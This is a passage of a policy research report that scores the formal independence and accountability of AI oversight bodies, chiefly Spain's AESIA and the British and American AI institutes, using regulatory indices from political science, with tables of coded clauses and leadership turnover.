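Koop and Hanretty tested these ideas with an ordered probit model. The model assumes that each authority has an unobserved level of quality, and that it gets a higher rating each time this level passes another threshold. In simplified form,

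quality = a × independence + b × accountability + c × (independence × accountability) + controls + country effect + error

The controls include the authority's staff numbers, experience and powers, and how effective the country's government is in general. If the third expectation is right, c should be positive.

Independence was associated with better work in all six main models. An authority with average characteristics had a 20% chance of getting at least four stars. Moving it into the top fifth for independence raised that chance to just over 40%, a larger effect than adding 100 staff. Broader powers had a similar effect.

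More accountable authorities did worse work in all six models, and the effect was statistically significant in most. Moving the average authority into the top fifth for accountability reduced its chance of a four-star rating from 20% to 11.6%. The effect was no longer significant when Koop and Hanretty used raw scores instead of latent trait scores, or measured staff numbers relative to the size of the economy.

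The estimate of c was about 0.39, but it was not statistically significant. If it were accurate, accountability would do a good deal of harm at the least independent authorities and almost none at the most independent ones. That would fit Majone's argument, but the data are too weak to support it.

### Why accountability might go with worse work

Koop and Hanretty's main explanation for their result is the kind of accountability they measured. Many public bodies must routinely produce annual plans, budgets and reports, which take up staff time without necessarily making anyone think harder about a particular decision. A duty to explain why an authority dropped a case might have quite different effects from a duty to submit accounts.

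Their other explanation is that accountability to politicians brings back the political influence that independence was supposed to remove. Majone recommended accountability to others besides politicians partly for this reason. The four items on plans and budgets make the explanation more likely, because an authority can get a high accountability score by needing politicians' approval before it acts. Some of the apparent harm from accountability may therefore come from political control.

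Causation could also run the other way, if governments impose more duties on authorities that do poor work. Koop and Hanretty tested for this and found no significant effect of an authority's ratings on its later accountability.

The ratings have several weaknesses. They combine a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, with the judgement of the publication's staff. Only about one in seven of the experts the publication identified replied to the survey. The publication sells the ratings, and Koop and Hanretty could not check how far the experts agreed. The ratings correlate only moderately, at 0.38 and 0.41, with two measures of competition policy and market dominance from the World Economic Forum's survey of business executives.

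The ratings also change very little from year to year, with an average correlation of 0.958 between adjacent years. The 315 observations therefore contain much less information than 315 independent observations would.

A more serious problem is that the publication's criteria for quality include something close to independence in practice. They include vigorously pursuing politically sensitive cases, such as cases against former state-owned companies or against distortions that the government itself supports. Part of the link between independence and quality may therefore come from how quality is defined, much as the conflict in Gilardi's index comes partly from its scoring.

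Accountability has the opposite disadvantage, because the publication's criteria do not include keeping parliament or the public well informed. An authority that spends a month preparing clear answers for a parliamentary committee gets no credit for them and may lose credit for the cases it neglected. Koop and Hanretty argue that political accountability is worth having for democratic legitimacy, even if it makes an authority's work somewhat worse.

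Germany's authority had few formal protections and few formal duties but ended the period with five stars, which is a reason not to read too much into either score. In the regressions, the general effectiveness of a country's government was strongly associated with better ratings. Hanretty and Koop had similarly found that the rule of law explains an agency's independence in practice better than its statute does.

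Koop and Hanretty think their findings on competition authorities should apply to other regulators, with one important qualification. Most regulators oversee a single industry, so they are more likely to be captured than competition authorities, which oversee the whole economy. An AI regulator that depended on a few large developers would be an extreme case, and protecting it only from ministers might not improve its work.

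### Evidence from other regulators

A 2012 study by Hanretty, Larouche and Reindl for the Centre on Regulation in Europe found that formal independence, accountability and perceived quality were all positively related. Irion and Ledger report that the study covered several sectors in five countries and measured quality by asking other regulators, regulated companies and academics. Its findings are more optimistic than those of the competition study, which may reflect the choice of countries, raters or accountability items. Neither study is large enough to settle the matter.

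Data protection authorities are particularly relevant because they already oversee some uses of AI. In *Assessing the Democratic Deficit of Regulatory Authorities*, Maman, Jordana and colleagues used data from 2021 and 2022 to score 49 regulators of data protection, food safety and finance in nine countries and at EU level. They measured accountability, transparency, outsiders' participation in decisions and the representation of different groups separately. Each quality has one score for what the law requires and another for what the regulator does.

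They then compared these scores with the average of each regulator's political independence and managerial autonomy scores. Regulators with more formal accountability tended to be slightly more independent and autonomous. Formal transparency and participation had no particular relationship with independence, but regulators with rules on representing different groups tended to be slightly less independent. Data protection and financial regulators had more formal accountability than food safety regulators.

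The positive result for accountability is weak, but it agrees with the competition study, which found no clear trade-off, and with the failure of Gilardi's item on reporting to parliament. Maman and colleagues measured formal accountability mostly with yes-or-no questions about whether a regulator must submit reports, answer requests, attend hearings or report its spending to an audit office. This may help explain the result, because a regulator can do all of these things without asking anyone's permission to act.

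The scores for accountability in practice are less reliable. Only 23 regulators answered the questions needed for most of these scores, and many of the others received a zero, which is the average on this scale. This would hide any relationship with independence.

One of the practical items has the same problem as reporting duties. Maman and colleagues count frequent meetings between a regulator's head and its parent ministry towards accountability, while Maggetti treats frequent contact with politicians as a sign of low independence in practice. A researcher who used both measures would find some conflict between accountability and independence because the same meetings count towards one and against the other. It is hard to tell from the number of meetings whether the head went to explain a decision or to receive instructions.

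Maman and colleagues also compare accountability in law and in practice. They found above-average scores for law and below-average scores for practice in Belgium, Denmark and the EU bodies, and concluded that these regulators do less than the law requires. The scores do not show this, because each one measures regulators relative to the others in the sample, and the formal and practical items cover different things. The formal items cover duties such as sending an annual report, while the practical items cover such things as complaint systems and the frequency of hearings. A regulator could carry out every legal duty and still score below average for practice.

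### What a single total hides

In the competition study, the correlation between independence and accountability is −0.16, which means that an authority's independence accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accountability. Independence is therefore almost no help in predicting how fully an authority has to explain itself. A single score for both would lose more information than it would if independent regulators were nearly always accountable too.

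A regulator's total score on Gilardi's index can be misleading. The invented regulator that scored 0.57 would score 0.72 if a law gave it sole authority over its sector, and 0.76 if the same law also abolished its annual reports to the government and parliament. That is higher than any of the 33 regulators in Gilardi's first study. Most of the increase would come from greater power and the rest from less accountability. The regulator's leaders would be no better protected than before, because the minister could still reappoint its head.

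Adding accountability as a positive component does not solve the problem, because strength in one area can then make up for weakness in another. The four invented AI oversight bodies below have the same average:

| Independence | Accountability | Powers | Average | What the body is like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | It can block a model, and nobody can make it explain why |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | A minister directs its considerable powers, but the public can see how it uses them |
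| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | It gives honest public advice that developers can ignore |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | It has moderate protection, duties and powers |

The first body is dangerous because it has large powers and hardly anyone can find out whether it is abusing them. An average score can make other dangerous bodies look merely weak. A body that scored 0.1 for independence, 0.1 for accountability and 0.9 for powers would average only 0.37, but a minister could use it to punish one developer and favour another without anyone having to give a reason.

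A profile that scores independence, accountability and powers separately, like the OECD's, shows these combinations, but only if the scorer assigns each legal provision to the right score. A duty to report for information counts towards accountability and should not lower the independence score. A minister's veto over next year's plan limits independence, so it should lower that score without raising the one for accountability. The authority to fine a company or stop a product counts only towards powers.

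The INDIREG tool follows only part of this approach. It scores accountability on its own axis but, like Gilardi's index, mixes a regulator's powers with its protection from ministers.

It also matters whom the body answers to. All eleven of Koop and Hanretty's accountability items concern the government or parliament. On the INDIREG tool, only 28 of the 100 formal accountability points are for reporting duties or control by an elected body. The other 72 are for publishing decisions, giving reasons, consulting the public, allowing appeals and having outside auditors. A regulator that did all of these but sent politicians nothing would get 72 points on INDIREG and close to the minimum on Koop and Hanretty's measure. A scorer should therefore say whether an AI oversight body answers to ministers, parliament, the courts or the public, since a body that reports only to its own minister may be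 hiding a great deal from everyone else.

Separate scores for independence and accountability make it harder to rank regulators, and the scorer still has to decide how much each item counts within each score. A low accountability score may be acceptable for a small advisory body but not for one that can keep a product off the market, so readers have to judge the scores together instead of looking for a high number on each.

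Publishing all the scores makes it harder for a regulator to mention only the flattering ones. In 2013, sixteen European media regulators answered a survey about the INDIREG tool. Twelve of them had applied it to themselves, and several had used the results to argue against possible future interference with their independence. None knew of any outsider who had used the tool to assess a regulator.

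## Scoring AI institutes and regulators from their legal texts

Spain's AESIA scores about 0.35 on Gilardi's index of formal independence, lower than all but one of the 27 separate agencies in Gilardi's first study. The best-known British, American and EU bodies are units inside a government department or the European Commission, so no legal text specific to them covers most of the index's questions about terms of office, dismissal and reappointment.

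Nobody appears to have published scores for AI oversight bodies on these indices. The scores for AI bodies below are original calculations that illustrate the method, and another scorer could reasonably reach different figures.

### The legal basis of four bodies

The British institute has no founding Act of Parliament. The government launched it in 2023 with a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the secretary of state introduced. The government's entry for it under its old name, *AI Safety Institute*, lists that department as its parent organisation.

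Ministers also decide what the institute works on. In a 2025 letter, a minister told the UK Parliament that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, and the government emphasised the institute's scientific research in its reply (also on Parallel Parliament).

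The Commerce Department created the American centre by administrative action. In November 2026 the centre had no head, according to Euronews' *¿Quién vigila la IA en EE.UU.?* (2026). A vacancy does not affect a formal score, because the items cover only the rules for the post.

The European Commission set up the AI Office within one of its departments, by its own decision, in January 2024. EU law reserves the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission, according to a Spanish government bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The law firm ECIJA (2026) reports that this year's amendments to the AI Act strengthened the office's exclusive competence over some systems built on such models.

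AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy. Its charter is a cabinet decree, *Real Decreto 729/2023* (BOE, 2023). Parliament authorised the agency in 2022, but the cabinet wrote the charter and can amend it with another decree. Gilardi's index has no item on who can change the rules, so a protection scores the same in a decree as in an Act of Parliament.

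### A zero or no score

A scorer has to decide which of these bodies belong on the scale before coding them. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* quotes a minimum test from the political scientist Mark Thatcher: an independent agency has its own powers under public law, is organisationally separate from ministries, and is neither elected nor managed by elected officials.

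The British and American bodies fail the requirement of legal separation from a ministry. So does the AI Office, if the Commission counts as a ministry. AESIA is legally separate, but its president is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee. The director, who runs the agency day to day, is subordinate to the president, so a strict scorer might exclude AESIA as well.

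Under Gilardi's convention of scoring ministries at zero, the three internal bodies would all score zero. The average for all four bodies would be 0.09, which is unrepresentative because the fourth body scores about 0.36.

Koop and Hanretty would leave the three bodies out. They left out the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department, and the Dutch competition authority for the period before it became independent in 2005. They considered comparing ministerial authorities with independent ones as two groups, but they had quality data for too few ministerial authorities.

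Excluding the three bodies avoids a false comparison, but only AESIA remains. It also makes the effect of a reform harder to measure. If Parliament made the British institute a separate agency and it scored 0.40, Gilardi's convention would show a rise from 0.00 to 0.40. Under Koop and Hanretty's rule, the institute would enter the data at 0.40, and the data would not show how much independence it had gained.

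### AESIA clause by clause

The codes below use the BOE text from May 2025, before the cabinet amended it. They treat the director as the agency's head. The last column gives other codes a careful scorer might choose.

| Item | Provision in the decree | Code | Other possible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: term | No clause | 0.00 | |
| Head: appointment | The governing board appoints the director, and the president proposes the candidate (Art. 16) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
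| Head: dismissal | The board can remove the director, with no list of permitted grounds (Art. 16) | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Head: other government posts | The director may not hold one (Art. 23) | 1.00 | |
| Head: renewal | No clause | 0.00 | |
| Head: independence a requirement | No, only qualifications, experience and aptitude (Art. 23) | 0.00 | |
| Board: term | No clause | 0.00 | |
| Board: appointment | The minister appoints the members (Art. 15) | 0.00 | |
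| Board: dismissal | No clause | 0.33 | |
| Board: other government posts | Most members must hold one (Art. 15) | 0.00 | |
| Board: renewal | No clause | 0.00 | |
| Board: independence a requirement | No (Art. 15) | 0.00 | |
| Formal statement of the agency's independence | "Technical independence" and full autonomy in its functions (Art. 8) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Duties to the government | Ministries approve its plans and check its results (Arts. 16, 39, 50) | 0.00 | 0.33 |
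| Duties to parliament | It sends an annual activity report (Art. 13) | 0.67 | |
| Who can overturn decisions | Only the courts, except in tax matters (Art. 9) | 1.00 | |
| Source of budget | The state budget and the agency's own income (Art. 42) | 0.50 | |
| Control of budget | The government's comptroller and the Court of Auditors (Art. 50) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Internal organisation | The decree fixes the main structure, and the board arranges the lower units (Art. 19) | 0.50 | |
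| Personnel policy | The agency fills its posts within limits that ministries approve (Arts. 28, 34, 40) | 0.50 | |
| Who regulates the sector | AESIA, alongside ministries and other authorities (Art. 4) | 0.25 | 0.00 or 0.75 |

The code for the director's appointment is the most misleading. Gilardi gives full marks when the board chooses the head, on the assumption that the board separates the agency from politicians. AESIA's board has nine members. The secretary of state chairs it, six members represent ministries, and the other two are the director and an outside expert. The board decides by majority, so the government can appoint or remove the director whenever its representatives agree. A scorer who treated the appointment as the minister's would give 0.00, which would lower the total from 0.35 to 0.32.

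Treating a different person as the head changes the total more. If the secretary of state counts as the head, the head earns only the 0.25 that Gilardi gives for appointment by the cabinet, and AESIA's total falls to 0.29.

The item on regulatory competence is doubtful for a different reason. The decree lets AESIA inspect and penalise companies as far as EU law provides, while the health and labour ministries keep their existing roles. In September 2026, El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported that the agency had been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. Yet the Congreso de los Diputados bill, published in June 2026, would itself give AESIA and other authorities the power to penalise.

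If AESIA cannot fine anyone until that law takes effect, a score of 0.00 is defensible for the period before then. A scorer who gives more weight to the bill's division of work among AESIA, the data protection agency and the judiciary's governing council could give 0.75. The total would be 0.30 under the first reading and 0.45 under the second, although ministers have the same influence over the agency in both.

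### Three ways to add up the codes

With all 21 items, the dimension scores for the head, the board, relationships, autonomy and competence give

(0.33 + 0.06 + 0.67 + 0.46 + 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.35

The second method drops the four items that failed Hanretty and Koop's test: both appointment items, competence, and duties to parliament. This leaves the competence dimension with no items, so the total is the average of the other four dimensions. The third method keeps those items but follows Hanretty and Koop's advice to treat a missing clause as missing data, which removes five items: the term and renewal of both the head and the board members, and the dismissal of board members.

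| Method | AESIA's score | Lowest, with the doubtful codes | Highest, with the doubtful codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 items | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Without the four failed items | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Missing clauses treated as missing | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of codes and hardly at all on the choice of method. At 0.35, AESIA comes just below Belgium's telecoms regulator (0.36) and France's food safety agency (0.37), and above only the German medicines institute (0.21). At 0.50, it would be ahead of a third of the agencies in Gilardi's first study. A single published figure for AESIA would hide this uncertainty, so a scorer should publish the doubtful codes with it.

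Treating AESIA's five missing clauses as missing data raises the score for the head from 0.33 to 0.50 but lowers the board's score to zero. Four of the five clauses had scored zero, while the fifth had given the board its only points, the 0.33 for having no dismissal clause. Hanretty and Koop's results on missing clauses suggest that the zeros for terms are fair.

Dropping the failed items narrows the range by a third to a half, mainly because the competence item is removed. This is a practical argument for leaving that item out of an index of independence. A scorer may be unable to establish what powers a new AI body has, let alone whether those powers are evidence of independence.

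### Controls that the items miss

AESIA gets full marks for a formal statement of its independence, but Article 24 of the decree requires the director to manage the agency according to guidelines from its parent ministry. Gilardi's index has no item on whether ministers can give instructions, so this requirement does not lower AESIA's score. The OECD's questionnaire covers government guidance, and AESIA would probably lose marks there.

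The ministries can also influence pay. A four-year management contract sets AESIA's objectives, maximum staff and resources, and takes effect only when two ministries approve it. Managers receive part of their pay as a performance incentive tied to their objectives, and the money for staff bonuses also depends on how far the agency meets the contract's targets. A ministry that wanted AESIA to spend its time on training courses instead of inspections could write that into the contract without instructing the director directly.

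The government's legal service represents AESIA in court under an agreement between the two. This would lower AESIA's score on Selin's measure, but none of Gilardi's items covers litigation.

These gaps matter because AESIA also supervises the government. The decree lets it issue binding reports on whether public bodies may start or continue using an AI system. A ministry whose system is under review may therefore have a representative on the board that can remove AESIA's director. Telephone regulators seldom face this problem to the same degree.

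Besides state money, AESIA may accept donations from private entities and income from sponsorship of its activities. Gilardi's funding item would count sponsorship by an AI developer in AESIA's favour, which raises the question of the agency's independence from industry. The clause permitting this income is not evidence that any developer has paid.

### What the internal bodies would score

A scorer who ignores the threshold problem can still work out roughly what a body without a charter would get. Take a unit that only gives advice, sits inside a department that controls its money and staff, and has no legal clauses of its own about its head. It gets 0.33 for having no dismissal clause and 1.00 for having no duty to parliament. Everything else is zero. If it has no board, the score for the head can stand in for the missing dimension:

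(0.055 + 0.055 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.07

Most of the 0.07 score comes from not having to report to parliament, which few people would consider a strength in an AI safety institute. Excluding the failed items lowers the score to 0.03, and treating missing clauses as missing data lowers it to zero.

This profile fits the British institute well and the American centre fairly well. The AI Office has a similar place in a hierarchy but different powers. It gets 1.00 for competence if the scorer counts it as the only regulator of general-purpose models, but 0.25 if the scorer counts it as sharing that power with the Commission.

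| Method | AESIA | AI Office, on this profile | Advisory unit in a department |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 items | 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Without the four failed items | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Missing clauses treated as missing | 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.00 |

AESIA ranks first under all three methods. Its lead is safest without the failed items, because even its lowest score, 0.26, is then far above the other bodies' scores. With all 21 items, the AI Office could overtake it if the scorer resolved every doubt against AESIA and gave the office full marks for competence.

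The AI Office scores higher than the advisory unit only because of the competence item, and without it the two tie. A body with no binding powers loses up to 0.20 on Gilardi's index from this item alone. If Parliament gave the British institute sole authority to approve AI models but left its head, staff and budget under the minister, its score would rise from 0.07 to 0.27. The institute would be much more powerful, which would give the minister a much stronger reason to interfere with it.

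These low scores leave out civil service law, which gives officials in London and Brussels some protection from arbitrary dismissal whether or not their unit has a charter. Koop and Hanretty had the same problem with competition authorities, because the relevant rule was sometimes in general administrative law. Counting such rules would raise the British and EU scores somewhat. But the rules protect a person's employment more than a particular post, and a department can usually move an official or reorganise a unit without dismissing anyone.

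### To whom AESIA answers

The agency looks different on Koop and Hanretty's eleven accountability items. The points below simplify their measure, with one point for a duty and two where the agency also needs approval. These points are not comparable with the scores from their latent trait model.

| Item | AESIA's duty under the decree | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Information to the government | It reports to ministries on its objectives | 1 of 1 |
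| Information to parliament on request | No clause | 0 of 1 |
| Annual plan to the government | The ministry approves it | 2 of 2 |
| Annual plan to parliament | No clause | 0 of 2 |
| Budget to the government | Two ministries examine it and the cabinet approves it | 2 of 2 |
| Budget to parliament | Parliament votes on it as part of the state budget | 2 of 2 |
| Activity report to the government | It goes to parliament through the ministry | 1 of 2 |
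| Activity report to parliament | Parliament receives it for information | 1 of 2 |
| Financial report to the government | The government's comptroller audits the accounts | 1 of 2 |
| Financial report to parliament | The accounts go to the Court of Auditors | 0 of 2 |
| Parliament can hear the head | No clause | 0 of 1 |

AESIA scores 10 out of 19 for accountability. It gets 7 of the 9 points for accountability to the government but only 3 of the 10 for accountability to parliament. Even its annual report reaches parliament through the ministry.

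General Spanish law narrows the gap. The constitution lets parliament request information from state authorities and makes the Court of Auditors answerable to parliament. Parliamentary committees can also ask public officials to appear. Counting these rules adds three points, all on items about parliament, for a total of 13 out of 19.

The government's side of the score partly reflects control, because ministers approve AESIA's plan and budget in advance. If the scorer gives no extra points for approval, AESIA has 7 of the 11 duties. AESIA must also publish its action plans on its website. This lets outsiders check the agency without a politician's help, but it earns no points on Koop and Hanretty's items.

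An advisory unit with no charter would get no points for duties of its own. That score would describe the British institute poorly, because its minister can ask to see its work at any time and must answer for it in Parliament, so the accountability belongs to the department. Koop and Hanretty's decision to leave out ministerial bodies therefore makes even more sense for accountability than for independence.

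### The independence that the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one authority that supervises AI systems on the market and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify such systems. Under Article 70, these authorities must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The article does not set a term of office for their heads, limit the grounds for dismissal or bar ministers from their boards. If a government wrote the required independence into an agency's charter, the agency would score 1.00 on Gilardi's item for a formal statement of independence, but this would add only 0.05 to its total.

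The Spanish bill suggests how loosely a government can read this requirement. It makes a directorate inside the ministry the notifying authority for many high-risk systems. The directorate also drafts Spain's AI rules and belongs to the secretariat of state whose head presides over AESIA. The Congreso de los Diputados text also lets the cabinet, on a proposal from the same secretariat, choose additional supervisors if the EU adds high-risk or prohibited systems.

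Article 74(8) is stricter about AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. Supervisors in these areas must be data protection authorities or bodies that meet comparable conditions of independence. EU law forbids data protection authorities from taking instructions from anyone, whereas AESIA's director must follow the ministry's guidelines.

The bill's explanatory notes give this special status of independence as the reason for assigning border systems to the data protection agency and justice systems to the judiciary's governing council. AESIA supervises most of the rest. The government thus chose other bodies where the law required more independence, which supports AESIA's low score better than any comparison with telecoms regulators. But this is only one country's choice, and the other bodies' expertise in their sectors may also have influenced it.

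### Clauses for an American regulator

In the United States, legislators can still write such rules before a regulator exists. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that large developers would need to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a regulator in the Commerce Department and a government power to block dangerous models.

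These accounts describe what the government could do to companies, which is enough to score Gilardi's competence item but not the items on the regulator's head, staff or money. With no protective clauses, a regulator inside the department would score 0.27 if it made the decisions alone and 0.12 if it shared them with the commerce secretary. Under Gilardi's convention for ministries, it would score 0.00.

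The index can also be used to estimate how much each clause Congress might add would change the score. The figures below assume a single head and no board, so each item about the head counts twice.

| Clause | Change in the total score |
|---|---|
| Sole authority over the sector, instead of an advisory role | +0.20 |
| No second term for the head | +0.07 |
| A ban on the head holding another government post | +0.07 |
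| A six-year term for the head | +0.05 |
| Appointment by the president with the Senate's approval | +0.05 |
| Control over its own staff | +0.05 |
| Fees from AI companies instead of federal money | +0.05 |
| Dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, instead of no clause | +0.02 |
| An annual report to Congress for information | −0.02 |

A legislator who drafted the bill to maximise this score would make some strange choices. Sole authority adds about nine times as much to the score as protecting the head from dismissal. Charging the companies also adds more than that protection, and reporting to Congress subtracts almost as much as the protection adds.

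After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the dismissal clause might not be enforceable anyway. Coding the post as one where the president can dismiss the holder at will lowers the score by only 0.04. Senate approval and control over staff are more likely to survive a legal challenge. A bill could also require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it blocks a model or decides not to, though this would not raise its score on Gilardi's index.

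## The record of AI oversight bodies and their reliance on AI companies

Britain's AI Security Institute has had three heads in just over three years. Its American counterpart has had at least four in under three years, one of whom lasted less than a week. On the usual measures of turnover, both look far more exposed to political influence than an ordinary regulator, although bodies this young would score badly even if their first heads had never left. The measures also omit the influence of AI companies, which decide whether either body can test a new model before its release.

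### Who has run the two institutes

Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Oliver Ilott, the British institute's founding director, had been promoted within the parent department and that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had taken over the month before. *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (Hersey, 2025) dates that news to October 2025. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

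President Biden's commerce secretary named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute on 7 February 2024 (Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024)). Kelly left a year later, sixteen days after President Trump took office (Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025)). Collin Burns became director in April 2026, followed by Chris Fall the same month. When Fall resigned in July, the head of its parent agency became acting director (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

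| Body | Head | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Oliver Ilott | November 2023 to September 2025 | Promotion |
| British institute | Adam Beaumont (interim) | September 2025 to August 2026 | Return to GCHQ |
| British institute | Henry de Zoete | Since August 2026 | |
| American centre | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Departure after a change of president |
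| American centre | Collin Burns | Less than a week in April 2026 | Dismissal |
| American centre | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resignation |
| American centre | Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | |

Ilott's start date in the table is assumed to be the date when the government launched the institute. The table also has a fourteen-month gap between Kelly and Burns. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news item, says that the venture capitalist David Sacks ran the centre before Burns. This is doubtful, because Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

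It is uncertain who now counts as the head of Britain's AI Security Institute. De Zoete arrived as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, but the introduction to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) calls both of them directors.

### Turnover and vulnerability after three years

The figures in this part are original calculations as of early December 2026. The three British heads have served about 22, 11 and 4 months, an average of 1.03 years, so the turnover rate (TOR) is 1 ÷ 1.03 = 0.97. The four known American heads have served about 12 months, a few days, 3 months and 4.5 months, an average of 0.41 years, so their TOR is 2.4.

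| Measure | British institute | American centre | Average regulator in Hanretty and Koop's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOR, all known heads | 0.97 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| TOR, only permanent heads who have left | 0.55 | 2.4 | |
| Political vulnerability (VUL) | 0.50 or 0 | 1.00 or 0 | 0.09 |

The American figure depends heavily on Burns. If a scorer ignored both Burns and the acting director, TOR would fall to 1.6. If one unidentified acting head served throughout the fourteen-month gap, TOR for all the heads would be 1.8.

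VUL has two possible values for each body because its definition is ambiguous. Ilott stayed on when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026), and de Zoete took over the institute a month later. If both events count as changes of government, there was one new head after two changes, and VUL is 0.50. If only a change of party counts, VUL is zero, because Burnham belongs to the same party as his predecessor, Keir Starmer.

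The American centre has been through one change of government, and its director left almost immediately afterwards, so its VUL is 1.00. A scorer who also required a new director to start within six months might score it zero, because the next known director started fifteen months after the inauguration.

These numbers should not be ranked with those of older regulators. Even if Ilott had stayed for the institute's whole life, its TOR would be 0.32. A body needs an average tenure of 5.3 years to match the sample's 0.19, and neither body has existed that long. On Hanretty and Koop's combined scale, the British institute would score −3.7 and the American centre about −11.5, while the lowest of their 87 regulators scored −2.03. Not counting Burnham's arrival as a change of government would raise the British score by 1.8 points, more than the gap between most regulators.

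It is fairer to ask how often an average regulator would lose this many heads in such a short period. If heads leave at random at a rate of 0.19 a year, about 12% of regulators would lose two or more in the 37 months that the British institute has existed, so its record is not very unusual. Only about 2% would lose three or more in the 34 months since Kelly's appointment, so the American record is harder to attribute to chance. However, the comparison is with West European regulators whose heads often have fixed terms, and officials who run a unit inside a department tend to leave sooner.

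The reasons for the departures are more informative than their number, because TOR counts Ilott's promotion the same as Burns's dismissal. Сизов relays a Washington Post report that Burns was forced out because of earlier work at Anthropic, an AI company in dispute with the administration. If the report is right, that is clear political interference. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) notes that nobody gave a reason for Fall's exit.

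De Zoete's appointment is also a poor fit for what VUL is supposed to detect. He had advised a Conservative education secretary and been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*), so the Labour government was unlikely to be rewarding a supporter. The post was also due to be filled, since Beaumont was only the interim director.

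The career moves do suggest a close relationship with the centre of government, which is one of the things Maggetti's more detailed method covers. De Zoete was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the work of setting up the institute (Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*). Ilott now leads an AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser for about a year. TOR and VUL would not capture any of these ties, however long the institute had existed.

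### Renaming, new duties and money

Ilott's survival in 2024 suggests that the change of government left the British institute alone. Seven months after the election, however, the new science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name. "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute," Kyle wrote in a written statement to the UK Parliament. Ministers made several other changes to the two bodies that turnover does not register:

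| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and gained a team on criminal misuse | The science secretary |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The commerce secretary, at the president's direction |
| July 2026 | The British institute's move to the Cabinet Office | The prime minister |
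| Autumn 2026 | CAISI became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name | The administration, after the president adopted the term for all AI |

Neither body has a founding statute, so the changes did not require legislation. A minister would have needed parliament's approval to make similar changes to a regulator whose duties are set out in law.

People disagree about how much the British renaming mattered. Kyle said that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said much the same. UKAuthority reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was disappointed. The criminal misuse team was new, though, and Kyle's statement committed it to working with the Home Office.

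The American change went further. NIST (2025) describes the reformed centre as industry's primary point of contact within the US government. Its duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies. The centre therefore has to look for dangers in American companies' products while arguing against foreign rules for them. It could do both honestly, but an alarming test result would make those rules harder to oppose.

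Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, viewed the 2025 reform more favourably. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the focus on security and testing, and said the challenge for lawmakers was to give the centre enough resources and authority.

The British institute moved to the Cabinet Office when the prime minister broke up its old department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, but an advisory unit scores 0.07 on Gilardi's index in either department. The institute's website still placed it in the abolished department at the end of November, so a scorer who relied on the website would also have recorded the wrong parent body.

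Governments can also bypass a body without changing it. In July 2026 the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Сизов notes that the named federal participants included the Commerce Department but not the centre, although the centre's job includes assessing cybersecurity risks.

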